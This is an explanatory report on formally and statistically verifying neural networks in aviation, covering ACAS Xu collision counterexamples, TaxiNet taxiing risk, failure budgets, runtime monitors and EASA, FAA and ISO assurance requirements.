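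Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the neural-network system prevents near collisions, in which two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They made favourable assumptions: the sensors are perfect, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, and the pilot or autopilot receiving the advisories follows each one at once.

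They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings before the network runs. A region of states then needs only a finite number of network runs, whatever the network's size. They divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets and traced each one backwards:

1. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier if the system had ordered a particular turn.
2. Run the networks on all the rounded states in that region and keep those where they really order this turn.
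3. Repeat until no earlier state remains, which proves the set unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is a valid start.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system orders a turn back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In another, the order changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

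Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes with the aircraft's own speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision using the original networks. The proof applies only if the aircraft's system includes the rounding step. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between checks.

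Random simulation would have missed most of this. A set of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout, but only 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, so about 93% of sets of the second kind would contain none. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, no colliding aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

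### A taxiing aircraft with a camera

This backward search requires a network with few inputs and a formula for them. Neither condition holds for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet receives a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. They divided the position into five classes and the heading into three, ran the network on 11,108 images and counted how often it mistook one class for another. It recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5%). The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities, so a standard program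 can calculate the risk of leaving the taxiway or exceeding a heading of 35 degrees.

The first two steps are short enough to work by hand from the published probabilities:

- The aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. The network's errors cause an unnecessary right turn with probability 0.266.
- The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. The errors cause another right turn with probability 0.037, which takes it past the heading limit.
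- The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098.

The sequence that begins with a left turn adds only about 0.000005 to the risk, because the network recognises a leftward heading in 95.7% of the images. The average accuracy for headings, 70%, does not show this difference. The risk of almost 1% comes from a very coarse model, in which a single turn changes the heading by a whole class, so it does not predict how a real aircraft would behave.

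Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard that rejects an image if certain neurons have values typical of large errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images and raised the accuracy for headings to 76%. The two-step risk falls to about 0.43%. The system aborts after ten rejections in a row. This would happen about three times in 100 million if successive images were independent, but they are not. Sun glare that causes one rejection may well cause ten in a row.

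The probabilities also have statistical errors. In 4,084 images with the aircraft on the centre line, the network never placed it at the far left, but the 99% upper confidence limit on the probability of that error is still 0.11%. The researchers left errors they had never observed out of the confidence analysis, and even so they could cover only four steps within two hours. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a later method that sets lower and upper limits on every perception probability, based on the number of images.

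The Markov chain treats each error as a new draw from the same distribution. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, separated the bright images from the dark ones, for which the network's accuracy on headings was 91% and 54%. They calculated the highest risk of straying too far from the centre line over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%:

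| Lighting | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark mixed at random at every step | 0.307 |

The mixed figure applies to an airport where the light changes from one step to the next. It is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Separate figures let the manufacturer restrict the system to bright conditions, although a 3% risk would still be far too high for service.

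If the order of the conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues look for an upper limit ε on the risk in each period and a constraint on the aircraft's state that still holds after each period. The risk over k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.02 and ten periods, this limit is about 18%.

### A failure budget

Where no single analysis covers the whole system, engineers can divide the permitted risk among its parts. Suppose the system is allowed at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour and uses the network's output 100 times per hour. The network has passed 460,000 independent trials without a failure, which shows with 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ per use. The network could therefore still fail up to 10⁻³ times per hour, which is 10,000 times the rate allowed for the whole system.

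The engineers therefore add a monitor, a separate program that detects wrong outputs and switches to a backup. It may miss one error in 10,000. By the same zero-failure formula, showing this with 99% confidence takes ln(100)/0.0001 ≈ 46,000 recorded errors with none missed. If proofs cover 98% of operation and the same bound holds in the rest, the monitor's task becomes much easier:

| | Without proofs | With proofs for 98% |
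|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour that no proof covers | 100 | 2 |
| Errors per demand, at most | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Errors per hour, at most | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Errors the monitor may miss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Recorded errors needed, none missed | 46,000 | 920 |

The bound for the unproved 2% needs its own test. If the 460,000 trials came from the whole of operation, only about 9,200 of them fell in the unproved part. With no failures in those 9,200 trials, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand. At two demands per hour, that gives 10⁻³ errors per hour, the same as without the proofs. The engineers get the figures in the table only if they draw all 460,000 trials from the unproved part.

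Collecting the errors is just as hard. A network that fails once in 100,000 demands needs 4.6 billion demands to produce 46,000 errors. With that many demands, the engineers could test the network and the monitor together and show directly that they meet the required failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per demand. Dividing the requirement between the two saves work only if the engineers can provoke errors, for example in a simulator, and if the monitor detects natural errors as reliably as provoked ones.

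The 98% also has to be a known share of the demands that occur in service, not a share of the input volume. If the true share is 95%, five demands per hour lack a proof, and the system causes up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per hour.

Multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of the conditions that cause the network's errors. If both use the same camera, glare may cause both to fail. If one in 100 of the network's errors has a shared cause like this, and the monitor misses all of those, its miss rate will be at least twice its limit of one in 200.

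Each of the two test results holds with 99% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be only 98%. For 99% confidence overall, the engineers can test each result at 99.5%, which requires about 530,000 trials and 1,060 errors. If they also estimated the 98% share from samples, they have to divide the permitted 1% chance of error among three results.

The calculation still leaves out failures of the backup. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm per hour and the backup fails dangerously once in a million activations. The false alarms alone then cause 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour, ten times the target. A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the system less safe by raising more false alarms.

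### Monitors

The simplest monitors check whether an output is physically possible, for example whether an estimated position has jumped further than the aircraft could have travelled. Others compare the input with the training data, or examine values inside the network, as TaxiNet's guard does. None of these checks proves that an accepted output is correct, so their miss rates have to be measured in tests.

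A monitor can also limit the controller's choices. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction to replace a single position estimate with a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then blocks every action that would be unsafe at any position in the set. In a simulated taxiing task with 15 states, a set of two neighbouring positions might still permit a turn, while a set with positions on both sides of the line might permit only stopping. The probability applies to each step separately. If each set has a 99% chance of containing the true position and the errors are independent, the chance that every set contains it over 40 steps is about 67%.

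Henzinger and colleagues carry out part of the formal proof while the system is running. Their monitor encloses the states the system can soon reach and verifies the barrier conditions only there, which takes far less computation than verifying them everywhere. If the vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 3.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The warning then comes in time for the backup to act. The monitor works without access to the controller but needs a reliable limit on how the vehicle can move during those 3.2 seconds.

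### Safety nets

If engineers have a trusted reference for every input, they can find the network's errors before installation and store the correct answers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies this design to two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Both have a complete table of correct advisories. The method has three steps:

1. Run the trained network on every entry of the table.
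2. Store the entries for which the network gives a different advisory.
3. In flight, look up each input in the stored list first, and use the network only if the list does not contain it.

The combined system agrees with the table at every entry, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the list longer. The developers can also train the network on the whole table without holding out test data, because it never has to handle an entry it has not seen.

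HCAS has 40 networks, each covering 53,792 table entries, and VCAS has nine, each covering 4,053,465. The researchers compared networks of different sizes and found that three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. Training them to pick the right advisory instead of reproducing the scores of all the advisories also helped. The networks then gave the right answer for at least 97% of the entries. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

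HCAS networks made more errors, probably because two of their three inputs are angles that jump from 180 to −180 degrees. The same jump preceded one of the collisions in Bak and Tran's analysis. The researchers suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which change smoothly, but they have not yet tested this.

Comparing the network with the table only at the table's entries guarantees nothing about real measurements, which lie between them. An earlier version of the design used a verifier to compare the two over whole boxes of inputs, which also covered the space between entries, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same altitude. When the comparison covers only single points, engineers can round every measurement to the nearest entry. If the 41 values for an angle are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the apparent position of an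 intruder 50,000 feet away by almost 4,000 feet.

The design suits functions with few inputs and an existing reference. Even for collision avoidance, the full specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified versions. The simplified horizontal case, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The design is of no use for a camera, because nobody has a table of correct answers for all images. Agreement with the table also doesn't prove that the advice prevents collisions, and checking that requires closed-loop analysis.

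### The model of the world

Every result about a whole system assumes a model of its surroundings, such as an intruder that flies straight, a pilot who obeys at once, or light that changes at random. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm that others can check. The paper states explicitly that the guarantee is relative to the world model.

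Critics doubt that anyone can supply such a model. In an essay from the same year, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He sees no prospect of modeling living organisms or whole societies accurately enough, or of measuring them precisely enough to use such models. Supporters can reply that a model only has to include everything that could happen, as a reachable set does, and need not predict exactly what will.

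This reply works for spacecraft, whose motion follows well-known equations with small errors. It works less well when other people are involved. Letting the intruder turn freely would make the ACAS Xu model more realistic, but a fast intruder could then always catch a slower aircraft. No controller could prevent that, so the safety property would be false. To get a useful result, engineers have to exclude such pursuits or give them a low probability, and either choice needs evidence about how pilots behave.

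A counterexample depends less on the model's completeness than a safety proof does. The collisions that Bak and Tran found involve an intruder flying straight at a constant speed. Real aircraft often fly this way, so adding more possible behaviour to the model would not remove these collisions. However, a single behaviour missing from the model may be enough to cause an accident in a system that was proved safe.

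## What assessors ask for and accept

A manufacturer that has proved properties and measured failure rates still has to convince an assessor that it chose the right ones. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives for developers, but that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use. Applicants therefore have to explain which objective each proof or measurement serves, and should ideally agree on this with the authority before doing the work.

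### The objectives in EASA's concept paper

In EASA's 2024 concept paper, objectives coded "LM" concern the trained network and those coded "IMP" concern its implementation. Most of the objectives that formal and numerical methods can help meet come in pairs, because the applicant has to show the same thing for the trained network and again for its implementation.

| Subject | Objectives | What the applicant has to show | Methods that can help |
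|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | LM-09, IMP-08 | How well the network performs on the test data | Failure counts with a confidence level |
| Generalisation | LM-04, LM-14 | How much worse it may perform on new data | Bounds from an independent test set |
| Stability | LM-12, IMP-09 | That expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not upset the output | Local robustness proofs, limits on the rate of change |
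| Robustness | LM-13, IMP-10 | How it behaves in adverse conditions, such as snow or inputs from outside the domain | Attacks, proofs over modelled disturbances |
| Intended behaviour | LM-10, IMP-11 | That it meets each of its requirements | Output ranges, monotonicity proofs |
| Equivalence | IMP-06, IMP-07 | That conversion and new hardware have not harmed its properties | Error analysis, comparison of two networks |

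EASA mentions formal methods for two of these subjects, robustness and equivalence. For robustness, it calls them promising but adds that they still appear "limited to local evaluations". For equivalence between the trained and installed networks, it expects applicants to need specific verification methods and gives formal methods as its example. This is the stronger endorsement, although researchers have studied equivalence much less than local robustness.

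The restriction to local evaluations matters most for stability, because LM-12 covers the whole operational design domain. Suppose a network has five inputs, and engineers prove stability around 10,000 test points for changes of up to 1% of each input's range. Each proof covers a box 2% wide in every direction, which is 0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ of the domain, so all the proofs together cover at most 0.0032%. With so few inputs, engineers can often divide the domain into adjoining boxes and attempt a proof for each one. A camera image has too many inputs for this, so they need a statistical argument that the test points represent operation. EASA also expects the size of the input changes to represent the domain.

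EASA acknowledges that theoretical generalisation bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, and MLEAP later found the same for deep networks. EASA instead suggests bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set in addition to the training data.

Applicants must also show that their verification is complete. Under LM-16, the performance evaluation has to cover all pairs of domain parameters. Ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, give 45 pairs and 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations of ranges. A few dozen well-chosen test conditions can cover these, but the domain contains 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, combinations of all ten parameters. The tests may therefore miss a fault that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once, which a proof over the whole domain would not miss.

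Even such a proof does not replace tests on the target computer. EASA recommends requirements-based testing for the trained network and calls it necessary once the network is part of the AI/ML constituent. It also notes that existing hardware guidance does not cover the features specific to graphics processors, so an applicant who wants to install one has to address that gap as well.

The objectives help determine which evidence the applicant has to renew after a change. If a manufacturer moves an approved network to a different computer, EASA expects no change to the learning objectives, so the applicant can keep the proofs about the trained network, but the implementation objectives apply again. If the same network has to work at another airport, most objectives of both kinds apply again because the domain has changed.

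### Matching methods to objectives

In the ForMuLA project with Collins Aerospace, EASA found that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour, which correspond most closely to LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10. For the bearing-life estimator demonstration, the partners also combined formal and statistical techniques to assess data quality. They deliberately recommended no particular tool, so an applicant cannot cite ForMuLA as approval of a verifier.

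MLEAP's final report, published by EASA, distinguishes image disturbances at the level of pixels, domain, objects, scenes and scenarios. These levels are useful for deciding what kind of evidence to seek. Formal methods suit pixel noise, because engineers can define the set of altered images. They also suit output ranges and monotonicity when the network has a few physical inputs. Statistical methods suit average performance and failure rates, which depend on how often each input occurs. For an unusual scene, such as a vehicle parked across a taxiway, engineers usually have neither a formula for the set of possible images nor a known frequency, so they have to rely on tests with selected examples.

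Most of what anyone can currently prove about a perception network is therefore local, but this is not true of networks with few inputs, as the ACAS Xu properties show.

### Why EASA excludes levels A and B

Initially, EASA will not accept any machine-learning constituent with items at assurance level A or B. It cites limited operational experience with its guidance and a lack of means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It intends to reconsider the limit as experience grows.

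The limit is stricter for ground equipment. Air traffic management uses two other scales, AL and SWAL, and EASA excludes AL 1 to 3 and SWAL 1 and 2. EASA's comparison of the scales places AL 3 and SWAL 2 alongside level C, which it accepts on aircraft. For unsupervised learning, where the training data has no labels, EASA initially accepts only level D and the corresponding ground levels.

An applicant cannot avoid the limit by adding a monitor inside the constituent. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a part a lower assurance level if an independent part protects against its failures. EASA does not allow this for items within a machine-learning constituent. A monitor like the one in the earlier failure budget may reduce the calculated risk by a factor of 10,000, but the network's assurance level stays the same.

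### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, which EASA applies through agreements on individual projects. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the most significant change is a single framework for all aviation sectors. If the proposal becomes law, applicants will no longer have to negotiate the basic requirements project by project.

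The framework needs a second proposal to connect it to the existing rules for each sector. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to issue this proposal in 2026. In September, EASA (2026) described its recent work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities and listed NPA 2025-07 but no second proposal.

EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August. In December 2026, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still called this issue "proposed".

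The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to give applicants a process that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic recognise. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing it together with SAE International. The draft has missed several target dates:

- An earlier version of EUROCAE's page gave 31 December 2025.
- In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments.
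- In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027.

As presented in 2025, the first issue of the standard covers only networks that learn offline from labelled data, and only up to level C, AL 3 and SWAL 2. An applicant cannot use the standard if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. It also leaves out information security and human factors. The draft covers ground levels AL 3 and SWAL 2, but EASA does not accept them in its 2024 paper, so a supplier of air traffic equipment could follow the standard and still be refused.

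Until the final text of ED-324 is published, an applicant who refers to it should state which draft it used, because SAE International and EUROCAE warn that even the number of objectives may change.

### The American route: a network that recommends cruising altitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications instead of general guidance. Where existing rules do not fit, it uses issue papers to record how an applicant will show compliance. Collins Aerospace chose its network for recommending cruise levels to try this process because a wrong recommendation would do little harm. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation.

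Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the paper that Collins submitted to start the process. It covered:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected it, the tools and the training settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria for the advisory function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which an approved issue paper records. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network still had to meet all the usual assurance requirements.

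This account mentions no formal verification. Darren Cofer of Collins, who co-wrote it, has promoted formal methods for years and would have had good reason to mention a proof if it had counted towards the agreement. Collins has separately described proofs of error limits for networks with few inputs, but nothing in the account connects them to this case. The approval shows that the FAA can accept a neural network at level D on the basis of documentation and tests, but not how much credit it would give a proof.

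The case is also a weak precedent for a camera-based network. Collins already had a conventional algorithm for the same task, which can supply a reference answer for any input, while a developer of a runway detector has no such reference.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about ED-324 because it emphasises the development process more than the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then provide evidence that the deployed system meets them:

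- precision: how closely the output agrees with the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain
- expected error in use
- level of confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

Formal methods fit this approach quite well. A limit on how fast the output can change addresses sensitivity directly, and an output range describes behaviour. However, the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" for outputs the model gives outside its domain. A proof that covers only the domain does not meet this part of the requirement, so engineers may need a second proof over a larger input set, or a monitor that rejects inputs outside the domain.

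### International standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. The user chooses the input domain and the property, then selects a suitable method. The standard sets no minimum radius or certified accuracy, so knowing that an assessment followed it does not tell an assessor whether the network is robust enough. MLEAP's report also cautions that EASA can use "robustness" differently from ISO/IEC documents. EASA includes corner cases and inputs from outside the training distribution, so proofs about small disturbances may satisfy the ISO/IEC definition without addressing most of LM-13.

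ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adds to ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. When a pedestrian detector fails to detect someone in dark clothing, the hazard is usually of the second kind. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI system and builds an argument that the evidence meets them. A proof or a failure rate can support one step in that argument, but the manufacturer has to explain why that step needs it and what covers the remaining hazards.

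### How much credit a proof deserves

Industry has argued for more credit. In a 2023 presentation, Cofer said that one of ForMuLA's goals was to propose formal methods as a means of compliance for key objectives, and that EASA had validated this. He also said that the project would position Collins as a technology leader. According to MLEAP Consortium slides, Numalis, one of MLEAP's three partners, sells formal analysis of AI systems and edits an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. These companies know the tools better than most regulators do, but they also benefit if regulators ask for them.

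Researchers have mostly left open how much evidence is enough. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods for specifying, analysing and checking properties in the evidence they recommend to the FAA, but they do not consider how much evidence would be sufficient for a given level of criticality.

EASA's caution is well founded for networks that process images, because most proofs about them are local. The case for giving proofs credit is much stronger for a network with a few physical inputs. If engineers have proved a limit on its error over the whole domain, checked the certificates and accounted for rounding, further random tests of the trained network add very little. An authority could reasonably accept the proof instead of those tests and concentrate on the sensors, the integration and the choice of property. EASA's initial exclusion does not distinguish between the two kinds of network.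 This is understandable while nobody has much experience, but it gives manufacturers little reason to choose designs that are easier to verify.

### What to hand over

For every figure, the applicant should provide the frozen network file with a checksum, the tool's name, version and settings, and the complete log, including timeouts and failed attempts. EASA also expects applicants to keep the data sets and data-processing tools under version control. The table lists what else the applicant should provide for each indicator.

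| Indicator | Claim it supports | What it assumes | Artefact to hand over | Question for the assessor to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound | The output stays within a limit for every input in the set | A sound tool and a margin for rounding | The property in physical units and as the tool reads it, with certificates | Which part of the safety analysis sets this limit? |
| Robustness radius | The decision stays the same within a set distance of one input | The distance measure describes real disturbances | The input, its label and the derivation of the required ε | Which disturbances in service are larger or of another kind? |
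| Certified accuracy | A given share of test inputs is correct and provably robust | The test set represents operation and nobody used it to choose settings | Results for each input, with timeouts listed separately | Who chose ε and the test set, and when? |
| Proved share of the domain | The property holds throughout the listed regions | The stated domain contains the inputs that occur in service | A map of proved, violating and undecided regions | How much of actual operation falls in the undecided regions? |
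| Failure probability with confidence | The component fails no more often than a stated rate | Independent trials, correct labels and the same mix of inputs as in service | The dated test plan, all trials and all earlier test runs | How many networks did the developers test before this one? |
| Generalisation bound | The error on new data exceeds the measured error by no more than a stated amount | Independent data from the same distribution as in service | The formula with every value entered in it | Is the bound small enough to be of use in the safety analysis? |
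| Deviation of the installed network | Its output differs from the trained network's by at most δ | The analysed order of operations, compiler and computer | The error analysis, compiler settings and results from the target computer | Does δ hold for every input or only for the test samples? |
| Reachable set | The system cannot enter an unsafe state during the stated period | The model includes everything the real system can do | The equations, starting set, period and limits on disturbances | What could other traffic do that the model leaves out? |

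An assessor can check some of this directly. One simple check is to tighten a proved limit until the property must be false. If an ordinary simulation has produced an output of y = 2, the assessor can ask the tool to prove y ≤ 1.9. If the tool reports success, it has an error or is reading the wrong network or property. Checking other steps, such as the conversion from the training framework, may require an independent specialist.

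Some assumptions remain uncertain until the system is in service, so EASA asks applicants to define target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. If an applicant calculates a failure probability by assuming that at most 0.1% of images are foggy, the operator should record the actual share, and the applicant should have decided beforehand what happens if it reaches 0.5%.

### Common overclaims

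A usable verification statement specifies the property, the input set and the network version, all of which "The network is verified" leaves out. An example is: "For every input in the attached region, the network with this checksum estimates a distance of less than 50 metres." If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the statement has to include that too.

"Certified accuracy is 66%, so the network fails 34% of the time." For the image classifier with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255, the other 33.96% consists of three quite different groups:

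- 16.46% of the test images, which the network misclassifies without any disturbance
- 10.92%, which it classifies correctly but for which a small change causes an error
- 6.58%, for which the verifier ran out of time

Only the first group can be used to estimate how often the network is wrong on undisturbed images, and only if the test set resembles the images the network will see in operation. For each image in the second group, a harmful change exists, but such a change may occur very rarely.

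An applicant who reports a large robustness radius also needs separate evidence that the network's answers are right, because a network that gives the same answer for every image has an unlimited radius.

If a network completes 460,000 trials without a failure, the trials support an upper limit on its failure rate of one in 100,000 uses, at 99% confidence. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year and use the network 100 times an hour, that limit allows up to 300 failures a year, so the trials do not show that the failure rate is effectively zero.

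A formal robustness assessment may have covered only independent changes to each pixel, so a pass does not by itself show that the network will cope with bad weather. The applicant should name the kinds of weather in the input set and show how the mathematical description of each one compares with real recordings.

The FAA has agreed on a method of compliance for one advisory function that uses a neural network, at level D. An applicant with a more critical function can reuse the structure of that evidence, but has to justify its own limits, data and tests.
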